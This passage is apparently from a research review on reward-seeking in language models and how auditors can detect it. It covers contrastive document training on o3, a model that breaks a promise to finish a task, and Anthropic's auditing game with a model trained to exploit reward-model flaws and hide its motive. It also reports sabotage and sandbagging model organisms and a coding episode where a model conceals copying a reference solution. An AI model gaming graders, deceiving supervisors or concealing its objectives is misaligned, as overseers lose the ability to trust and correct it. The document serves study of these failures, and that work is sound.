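*R* is the share of valid responses with feature *f*, here comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the documents describe a grader that prefers *f*, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that they describe another authority that prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed users over the grader would have a negative gap.

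The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, and used comprehensions. A model whose goal is to help users might similarly infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. Thousands of documents in which users want the opposite make that inference harder.

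Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare when a feature is already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes in 98% of its programs, the rate can rise by only two more points. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore replaced each rate *R* with its log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

The experiment tested three features: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. These are style choices, so the model has little independent reason to favour one option. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which served as a control because it should matter least to a model writing code.

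### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of feature, authority pair and direction, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just been better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The researchers found that none of several other explanations, including longer reasoning that gave the model more chances to recall the documents, adequately accounted for the rise. The pattern was clear on short Python tasks but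 mixed on two of the four main sets, including longer programming exercises.

They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the main test, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, but can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then break the promise to finish the task, or keep the promise and admit failure. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

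| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. The large change came in the copy that learned its grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. An auditor who tested only that copy would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

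In one transcript the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run software tests, and it made the promise and used the forbidden tool. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

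These results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints were not the o3 model that OpenAI released. The honesty documents also described situations similar to the main test, so the effect might be weaker in less familiar ones.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

A rising gap would mean little if the method always pointed to the grader, so Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and the company's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the method still identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. This is plausible,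 because the training did move the results towards users, but it means the method may miss a weak disposition.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass software tests by editing the test files. The table shows their average grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python tasks, across the three opposing authorities.

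| Model | Original version | Reward-hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change how it builds lists, so the results suggest that training on a loophole can teach a model to seek the grader's approval more broadly. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the reward-hacking training more strongly than Kimi did.

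The evidence is much stronger for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi. Each figure comes from a single round of document training per copy. When the researchers repeated one round five times on a smaller model, with largely overlapping documents, the final share of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. That 4-point range is small compared with gpt-oss-120b's 53-point rise, but it matters more for Kimi, whose gap against users rose only from 0 to 7 points.

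### The attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), the blogger vigji reports that the o3 finding did not replicate on Olmo 3. The developers of this open model have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs check the answers.

One possible reason is that the two models were trained differently. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be strongest where reinforcement learning has been most intense, and AI companies train their models heavily on coding tasks with obvious signs of grading, such as software tests. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too few tasks in which thinking about the grader helped.

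Olmo might also have a weaker concept of a grader, but there is some evidence against this. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three weeks of this reinforcement learning. The version with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. But a model can notice a test without trying to please its grader, so Olmo may have become more aware of evaluation without becoming more reward-seeking.

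The lack of safety training in the o3 run is another possible reason. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' forum post, suggested that safety training would make a model more likely to side with OpenAI's leadership. But the commenter pointed out that gpt-oss-120b had received safety training and still favoured the grader before any reward-hacking training. Safety training might make models favour the grader less, but it doesn't reliably prevent this.

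The method may also have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training settings extensively before getting reliable results, and warn that a null result on a new model could mean the settings were poor. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, they explain that too little document training leaves a model able to answer questions about the grader's preferences but unlikely to recall them while working on a task. Too much makes it write text like the documents during tests. Models can also draw the wrong lesson. The researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes did, but because it believed the developers had already erased those abilities.

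A null result would be more convincing if the same documents revealed a gap in a version of Olmo trained to please its grader, because that would show that the method works on this model. vigji has published the code, documents and test outputs, so other researchers can check how well the copies absorbed the documents. For now, the o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the Olmo result is a reason not to assume it always does.

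### When the model knows the criteria

A reward-seeking model needs information about what its grader rewards, and a clear criterion written to help auditors could provide it. The stent policy doesn't see the rubric, but a later model's training data might include a published copy. That model could then learn to ask patients where they live only when a conversation resembles a test of its medical advice, and to ignore the answer.

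This is an inference. Højmark and colleagues found that documents about a grader's preferences can change a model's behaviour, but the preferences were invented, and the researchers did not compare clear criteria with vague or secret ones. The model that answered 4 shows only that a description of a grader can sometimes override a user's request.

Keeping the criteria secret wouldn't necessarily stop a model from pursuing the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check, then tailored their answers to it. Secrecy would also make it harder for people to notice where a criterion rewards something the developers don't want. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that models learn to put reward first whenever they see such a conflict between what training rewards and what the developers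 intend. If so, readable criteria could help prevent reward-seeking by letting developers find and remove these conflicts, though no experiment has tested this either.

Developers can't fix reward-seeking by adding a criterion against it, as He and colleagues did for self-praise. A judge could recognise self-praise in the response, but a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one can write the same response. If developers penalise the policy for mentioning the grader in its reasoning, it might only learn to leave those mentions out.

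The criteria could still help auditors design a test. For the stent rubric, they could train one copy of the policy on documents in which graders reward asking for the location and doctors prefer an immediate general answer. They could train a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy asked for the location much more often than the second, the habit would depend at least partly on what the policy had learned about its grader. With an opaque reward, auditors could still test a neutral habit such as using quotation marks, but they would have no written criterion to help them choose which medical habit to test.

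## What do blind audits and interpretability methods find?

The two-copy test only helps auditors who already suspect that a model is seeking its grader's approval. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover such a motive without knowing what to look for. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated it. The experiment comes closer than any other published work to testing whether human auditors can work out what a language model learned from its reward.

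### A model built to please reward models

The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalising health advice that tells people to see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents, such as company memos and paper abstracts, that presented these flaws as the findings of a real Oxford study. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the documents, much as Højmark and colleagues later did with invented preferences.

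They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model first imitated answers that exploited them, then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was in effect a rubric. A judge checked each response against the written list of flaws, gave points for exploiting them, and deducted many points if the response mentioned errors in reward models. A quarter of the prompts tried to make the model reveal its motive. On new prompts of this kind, it discussed the flaws in 39% of responses before reinforcement learning and 3% afterwards.

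The other five flaws were never criteria in the reward. One was a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. The table shows how often the model exploited each group of flaws when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-back flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating answers | 33% | 34% |
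| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model learned to exploit the held-back flaws much more often, even though no criterion rewarded them. When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the exploitation rate for these flaws ended at only 20%. The model therefore seems to have learned from the documents that the rewarded habits had something in common. It also picked up new preferences from news articles in its prompt, more often when an article attributed the preference to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers.

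Hitchhiking may explain some of the increase, because a response that exploited a held-back flaw still earned points if it also exploited a trained one.

### Four teams

The teams first had about a day to look for anything concerning. They were then supposed to explain why the model added verses about its own poems and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the verses to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 flaws.

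Three teams of Anthropic researchers had the model's parameters and samples of its training data. The samples contained 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text, with about 450 sequences of invented documents mixed in. They also included about 70,000 example answers and 10,000 of the highest-scoring responses from reinforcement learning. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model and read its replies. No team received the criteria the judge had used.

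| Team | Access | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | not found after 14+ | 70+ |

"Discovery" means learning that the model knew about the invented flaws. Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause. After discovery, the other teams could easily get the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

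These times are a poor guide to which tools work best, because luck and skill clearly affected them too. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, but one member in New York solved the problem before most of the others, in California, were awake. The researchers put that person and everyone who had seen the solution in Team 1. Before the game, another researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had spent nine hours on a prototype of the model without finding its objective.

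### How each team got there

Team 1 used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Soubki and colleagues used to track features during training. At each token, one layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping nearly all the features at zero for any one token. The features have no labels, so researchers work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Reading these texts was very helpful in the game because some of them were the invented documents.

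The Team 1 researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." They then looked through the features active at the full stop. After almost 200, they found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models, which led them to the documents.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting its odd habits. One feature was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. Through related features, the team found a few example answers in which the researchers had accidentally left a tag for the model's private planning notes. The team used the tag to get the model to reveal more habits, then put a list of them into a prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about flaws in reward models.

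Team 3 began the model's reply as a private note ending with "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Across hundreds of attempts, the model sometimes brought up reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for these terms, but first found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that the model had reused. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have worked immediately.

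Team 4 came close. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team couldn't tell whether the model's habits had a common cause or developers had trained each one directly. The other teams could see that the data contained no examples of some habits.

### Data, behaviour and internal features

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding documents in the training data. Marks and colleagues later tested how much each kind of evidence could have revealed to the teams. This follow-up wasn't blind, so it shows which methods could work but not whether an auditor would think to try them.

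Searching the data was surprisingly effective. Half of the texts containing "AI model" were invented documents, compared with 1 in 10,000 texts overall. When a small separate language model ranked texts by how close they were in meaning to Team 1's sentence, an invented document came 20th. The fastest solution therefore didn't require a sparse autoencoder, or even the model being audited. But searches based on a habit were less reliable. For example, fewer than 1 in 400 texts containing both "movie" and "recommend" were invented documents.

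The model's behaviour also gave clues. When the researchers had the model continue Team 3's unfinished note, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or human feedback, and another 16% described specific habits. The model revealed more when it wasn't writing as the assistant. When it was asked to complete a description of why "the assistant" behaved strangely, 11.4% of its completions attributed the behaviour to flaws in reward models. This figure may be unrealistically high, since the model mentioned them 2.4% of the time even when given an empty prompt.

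Sparse autoencoders were most useful where searching failed. If an auditor has only an example of the behaviour, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate, searching for similar texts usually finds more recipes. The model's features can connect that recipe to documents about reward models. The researchers ranked a million features by how active they were on such examples. They also ranked them by their effect on the odd part of the response, *C*, given the prompt, *P*:

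$$\text{effect}=\log p(C\mid P,\ f\times(1+\alpha))-\log p(C\mid P,\ f\times(1-\alpha))$$

With α = 4, this compares the probability of *C* when the feature's activity is five times normal with the probability when it is minus three times normal. The table shows the highest-ranked feature related to flaws in reward models.

| Behaviour | Rewarded directly? | Rank by activity | Rank by size of effect |
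|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate in an omelette | yes | 18 | 5 |
| Atomic number of gold | yes | 18 | 63 |
| Verse about the poem | no | 51 | 8 |
| Compliment in a Chinese reply | no | 27 | 3 |

An auditor could read 50 or 60 features in an afternoon. Their ranking by effect is also some evidence that they help cause the behaviour. However, the researchers chose α after seeing which values worked, and they ignored the direction of the effect because some features appeared to suppress behaviours they should have encouraged. They also used a sparse autoencoder trained after the game, which represented the flaws better than the teams' autoencoders did.

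Another method worked without an example of odd behaviour. The researchers looked at which features were active at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply in 100 ordinary conversations. Only 83 features were active in more than 90% of the conversations, and two of these were about flaws in reward models. An auditor who thought to look there might have found the objective quickly.

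### What the criteria would have added

The 47 criteria the judge used cover 90.4% of the 52 flaws, so a team given this list would have had just enough to pass that part of the grading. Without it, Team 4 spent more than 70 researcher-hours and found fewer than 15% of the flaws.

The list would not have explained the verses about poems, because no criterion rewarded them. An auditor might have concluded that training had taught the model 47 separate habits and that the verses were an unrelated quirk. The version trained without the documents had the same criteria but exploited the held-back flaws much less often, so a reader of the criteria could not have told which version would go beyond them.

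One criterion would have been a strong clue, though, because it penalised responses that admitted reward model errors might affect a model's behaviour. Auditors would probably have wondered why, and searching the data for "reward model" would have led them to the documents. With both the criteria and the training data, they might have solved the game within minutes. The criteria alone would have been less helpful, although Team 4 could have used them to notice which habits were missing from the list.

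The auditors would still have had to test the model to learn which criteria had affected it. Every criterion on the list was in the reward, but the model exploited the trained flaws in only 37% of the relevant responses on average.

The successful teams did, in a sense, find readable criteria, because the documents describe what reward models supposedly reward. Once the teams had these documents, they completed their lists easily, which is indirect evidence that a written account of the reward can help auditors. But the game mostly tested whether teams could find such an account. A developer who saw "add chocolate to recipes" in a rubric would delete it. The flaws in the game stand for mistakes that developers haven't noticed in an opaque reward model, so in practice there would usually be no written account of them to find.

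### The replication on Llama

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and released the result. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They then trained the model to resist questions about its motives.

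The new model hid its objective better than the original. An AI interviewer almost never got it to mention flaws in reward models, even when the interviewer knew about them or could write the start of the model's replies. Having the model complete descriptions of "the assistant" had worked 11.4% of the time on the original but almost never on this one. Whether these methods work may therefore depend on how thoroughly a model has learned to hide its objective.

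Internal features were more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies, one also activated when the model exploited a flaw, for instance by quoting a country's population or urging the user to vote. The same feature was active on the documents.

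In their summary, the researchers describe the feature as related to reinforcement learning, but in ordinary conversations with the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and also to machine learning. The researchers knew which habits to look for. An auditor who didn't might have taken it for a chemistry feature and moved on. The researchers did not run a blind audit, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped one.

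*When are concealment features learned* builds on the release and discusses 43 features that are consistently more active when the model conceals its objective. At least one was absent from the original Llama, so training seems to have created it. Features like these could help monitor a model for secrecy, but researchers need examples in which they know the model is hiding something to identify them.

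### Signs of grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic looked for internal signs of a similar tendency in models it had not deliberately given a flaw. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search through tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns a network's internal activity into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. They train together to make the reconstruction accurate, which encourages informative descriptions.

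Anthropic used a Claude model to check whether descriptions of 50 random tokens from each episode mentioned a grader or a scoring rubric. In about 5% of episodes, they did even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. A second check looked for signs that the model was trying to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended. It flagged 0.5% of all episodes, including some in which the prompt mentioned grading.

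The true rate could be higher than these figures because 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode, or lower because natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. Anthropic says it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and that an average across training may not describe the finished model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluator models are mostly from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

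Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, reports a more detailed study of coding tasks. Anthropic sorted its training environments by how likely they were to let the model exploit an AI judge. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk group, and it increased over training mainly in that group. Attempts to game the grader appeared almost only there. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

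Anthropic sorted the environments using information about their prompts and objectives, and the results followed the same pattern. This gives some support to the idea that knowing how a model is graded helps predict where problems will appear. But it wasn't a blind forecast, because the Claude model that made the final judgment on each episode also saw a summary of the training environment, which could have influenced its verdict.

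Anthropic therefore checked the result with a simpler method, recording the network's activity on phrases such as "The Assistant is writing code", with and without an added statement that a judge would grade the work. The difference gives a direction associated with being graded. Activity in the high-risk environments was closer to this direction, especially in episodes already flagged for grader awareness. Sparse autoencoders failed at the same task. Anthropic suspects the autoencoders had no suitable feature for such a complex idea, or its procedure for interpreting features missed it.

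Anthropic tested whether the model's awareness of grading affected its behaviour by suppressing internal directions associated with grading while the model wrote code. Some habits that graders encouraged became less common, such as describing minor decisions as judgment calls or drawing attention to its own good conduct. Anthropic saw no large increase in misconduct. The internal signs of this awareness were weaker in deployment, so some habits learned for the grader may be less common there.

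These analyses used a somewhat different version of the model than the one Anthropic released. They also can't replace the reward criteria. If a description mentions "the grader", the model may be considering its score, but an auditor would need the rubric to check whether the model is right about what earns points.

In one coding episode, the model copied from a reference solution it had found in the project's history and did not mention the source when it reported its work. In its written reasoning, the model presented this choice as ordinary engineering, but the natural language autoencoder's description referred to making it look like ordinary engineering. A monitor meant to detect boredom happened to flag the episode. An auditor could not have predicted the copying from a criterion that rewards working code, but could have found it by comparing the submitted code with the reference solution.

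### Newer games and benchmarks

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same game again once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that there are too few experts. Many newer tests therefore use AI investigators.

Anthropic trained the 56 models in AuditBench not to confess their hidden behaviours when asked directly. The benchmark's AI investigator did best with tools that use only the target model's replies, although tools that examine the model's internal activity sometimes helped. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. The original game may therefore have been unusually easy for teams with access to the data. Real rubric training doesn't include documents that explain the habits it produces.

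Researchers have planted different faults in other games. The UK's AI Security Institute had one team build models that deliberately underperform on tests, and studied how well ten methods could detect them. In 2026, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, then ran a blind audit. The models misbehaved when used inside the company but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who tested them only on ordinary users' questions could easily have missed the problem. However, they had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so catching them would be weak evidence that auditors could catch a model that hid it.

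In the original game, all four teams audited the same flawed model, and their instructions implied there was something to find. Nobody audited a normal model for comparison, so the game didn't measure how often auditors would blame a harmless quirk on a hidden objective. But two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, a side effect of the invented documents. Others searched for secret messages in the atomic numbers and population figures the model kept adding.

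The researchers also knew the correct answer, which is rarely possible when faults arise by accident. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. A policy trained on that reward model could learn both habits without reading about them. In that case, auditors would find no document describing them in its training data.

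## Can an opaque reward be turned into readable criteria?

When an opaque reward model has faults that nobody has written down, researchers can try to describe them. They can search for criteria that reproduce the reward model's choices or explain the human preferences it learned from. They can also have a language model store what it learns as written instructions that people can read. If these methods worked well, rubrics would lose much of their advantage over opaque rewards, because people could read either.

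### How ARGO writes a rubric

In March 2026, OpenAI published Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method that searches for a rubric that makes a judge choose as a reward model does. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, which typically describe some criteria and how to score them.
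2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses. The software measures how closely these comparisons match the reward model's and gives the rubric a score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

The judge stays the same throughout, and only the rubric writer learns. For each pair, let *p* be the probability that the reward model assigns to the first response being better, and let *q* be the judge's probability when it uses the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average of

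$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the reward model's probability is 0.8, a judge's probability of 0.7 adds about 0.03, while one of 0.3 adds about 0.53. The search therefore penalises a rubric far more for reversing a confident choice than for making the same choice with slightly less confidence.

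### What the rubrics exposed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

In one of the best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model, accuracy ranked fourth of eight categories. Concrete deliverables, such as code or lists of names, ranked second, with the note "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also listed apparent biases, including accepting the user's premise and penalising a refusal to guess. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such a reward could produce confident answers with more invented content.

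The experts' rubric put more emphasis on exact answers with few extras. It penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email, and favoured refusals of under 60 words. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so these differences don't come only from their tastes.

A third reward model scored the appearance of web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken. An auditor who knew that the model was trained on people's comparisons of how pages looked might have guessed that it would give less weight to whether they worked. The rubric made this explicit, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for working pages.

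The emphasis on content quality is puzzling, because the researchers describe the pages in each pair as having the same content and differing only in presentation. If so, differences in content quality can't have caused one page to score higher. The criterion may really describe how well a page displays its content, or the search may have kept it because it did no harm.

### What 76% agreement leaves unexplained

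On pairs that ARGO had not used in its search, rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. If they tested the second group of rubrics against raw choices, noise in those choices would account for some of the difference.

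The judge and the reward model still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. These may be close calls that would hardly affect training, or they may reflect a consistent preference that no criterion covers, such as the one for redundant spacing that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in an open reward model. The average agreement rate can't distinguish these cases. One rubric for a whole domain is also bound to miss some distinctions, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that sales reports and legal documents may need different criteria.

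Some of the agreement may come from the judge rather than the rubric. A capable judge with no rubric would often agree with the reward model, since both tend to favour good answers. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often the two agree without the rubric.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the reward model uses the stated reasons. Suppose a reward model simply gives longer replies higher scores, and ARGO explains the model's choices with the criterion "gives the patient thorough advice". Longer replies are usually more thorough, so the judge and the reward model will mostly agree. They will disagree when a short reply covers everything and a long one is repetitive. The test data may contain few such pairs, but training on this reward could produce many repetitive replies, because repetition is an easy way to make a reply longer.

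Researchers could test the reasons by editing responses and scoring them again. To check the note about minor inaccuracies, they could add a small error to a response with working code, and separately remove the code but leave the facts correct. If the second change lowered the reward model's score much more than the first, the note would be well supported. Sodhi and colleagues report no such test, so their rubrics are best read as hypotheses about the reward model.

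As the search made the experts' rubrics more accurate, it also made them less explicit. During the first 200 steps, many rubrics had strict rules, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score of any response with an invented citation. Later rubrics had percentage weights, such as 30% for doing the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the caps and weights were gone, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. These simpler rubrics matched the reward model better on new pairs, but an auditor could no longer tell from them how much accuracy counted.

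### Criteria from human choices

Other methods extract criteria directly from preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model read each pair of responses and the person's choice between them, then propose principles that would explain that choice. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the method keeps the principles that best predict people's choices.

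Ordinary preference data is a poor test of this method because a judge without a constitution already agrees with most of the choices. The researchers therefore reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, and extracted constitutions from half of them. On the other half, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one, so the constitutions gave it information it lacked. How well a constitution explains the labels also depends on the judge that applies it. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing with constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

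Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) at Amazon provide evidence of how different such explanations can be. They compared their method with five others, including Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and AgentEval, by measuring how often a judge using each method's rubric predicted people's choices in four datasets.

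They also tested how easily a response could cheat the rubric. For each criterion, a language model wrote responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The exploit rate is the share of these responses that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirmed as violations.

| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Share that apply to a prompt | Choices predicted | Exploit rate |
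|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 63% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, original | 20 | 58% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, selected to predict choices | 20 | 34% | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten to resist exploits | 18 | 58% | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Four of these rubrics predict between 67.5% and 68.7% of choices, though one has about three broad criteria and another has twenty that rarely apply. AgentEval writes its criteria from task descriptions, without using preference data. An accuracy of 68% is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered people's reasons. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the judge's existing standards for a good answer. With the smallest of the three judges, the PReMISE rubric selected to predict choices did worse than no rubric.

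One version of PReMISE improved the predictions by dropping criteria that often separated two responses but didn't reliably favour the one people chose. Another version rewrote criteria to close loopholes, which lowered the exploit rate but left the predictions almost unchanged. Roy and colleagues leave training with these rubrics as rewards to future work, so we don't know whether a policy would find the same exploits.

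Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) take a more statistical approach in *What's In My Human Feedback?* For each pair of responses, they represent each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and use a sparse autoencoder to break the result into 32 features, of which about four are active on average. A language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates how the feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

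These features achieved 67% of an opaque reward model's improvement over guessing, averaged over seven datasets. They also showed that in data from LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning response often contained toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance.

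Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations people had written for their choices in one dataset. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. People don't always know why they chose something, but this comparison gives more direct evidence about their reasons than predictive accuracy does.

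The researchers still can't be sure that the features cause people's choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't. For example, LMArena users might vote against refusals because many sound preachy, but a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise every refusal. So a correlation in the data is worth an auditor's attention even if it misrepresents what people wanted.

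### A reward model with labelled parts

Another approach is to build a new reward model that people can read from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduce SARM, which calculates its reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i* of a sparse autoencoder at the end of the response, and $w_i$ is a weight learned from human preferences. The formula resembles a rubric score, with features in place of the judge's verdicts. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.5 for the best of the other models tested, so its more readable structure didn't make it less accurate.

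ARGO's explanation is separate from the reward model and may not match it. SARM computes the score from its features and weights, so changing a weight has a predictable effect on the score. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety-related feature, safe responses to safety prompts scored higher and other scores barely changed. They did not train a policy on the adjusted reward.

The labels are less certain than the weights. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activate each feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of that feature's three sample texts is a stock invitation to ask further questions. The feature might therefore reward polite endings as well as ethical content. The largest version also has about 65,000 features, up to 192 of which can contribute to a single score, so an auditor would again have too many criteria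 to read.

### Editing a criterion

ARGO's practical value depends partly on how reliably developers can edit a criterion to remove an unwanted preference and get a better policy as a result. Sodhi and colleagues leave this question open. They propose training a policy with a judge that uses the edited rubric, then checking both the targeted behaviour and any new faults. For example, developers could delete the words about minor inaccuracies, train one policy with the original rubric and another with the edited one, and count the false claims in each policy's responses.

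The sycophancy experiment by Gaebler and colleagues is encouraging because changing the weight of one criterion changed the trained models as intended. But they had first split up rubric items that combined different behaviours, so that they could adjust each behaviour separately. ARGO's criteria are broader. One category for the ordinary users' reward model covers matching the user's tone, affirming their feelings and sounding warm or confident. A developer who removed it to reduce flattery might also make the policy less kind.

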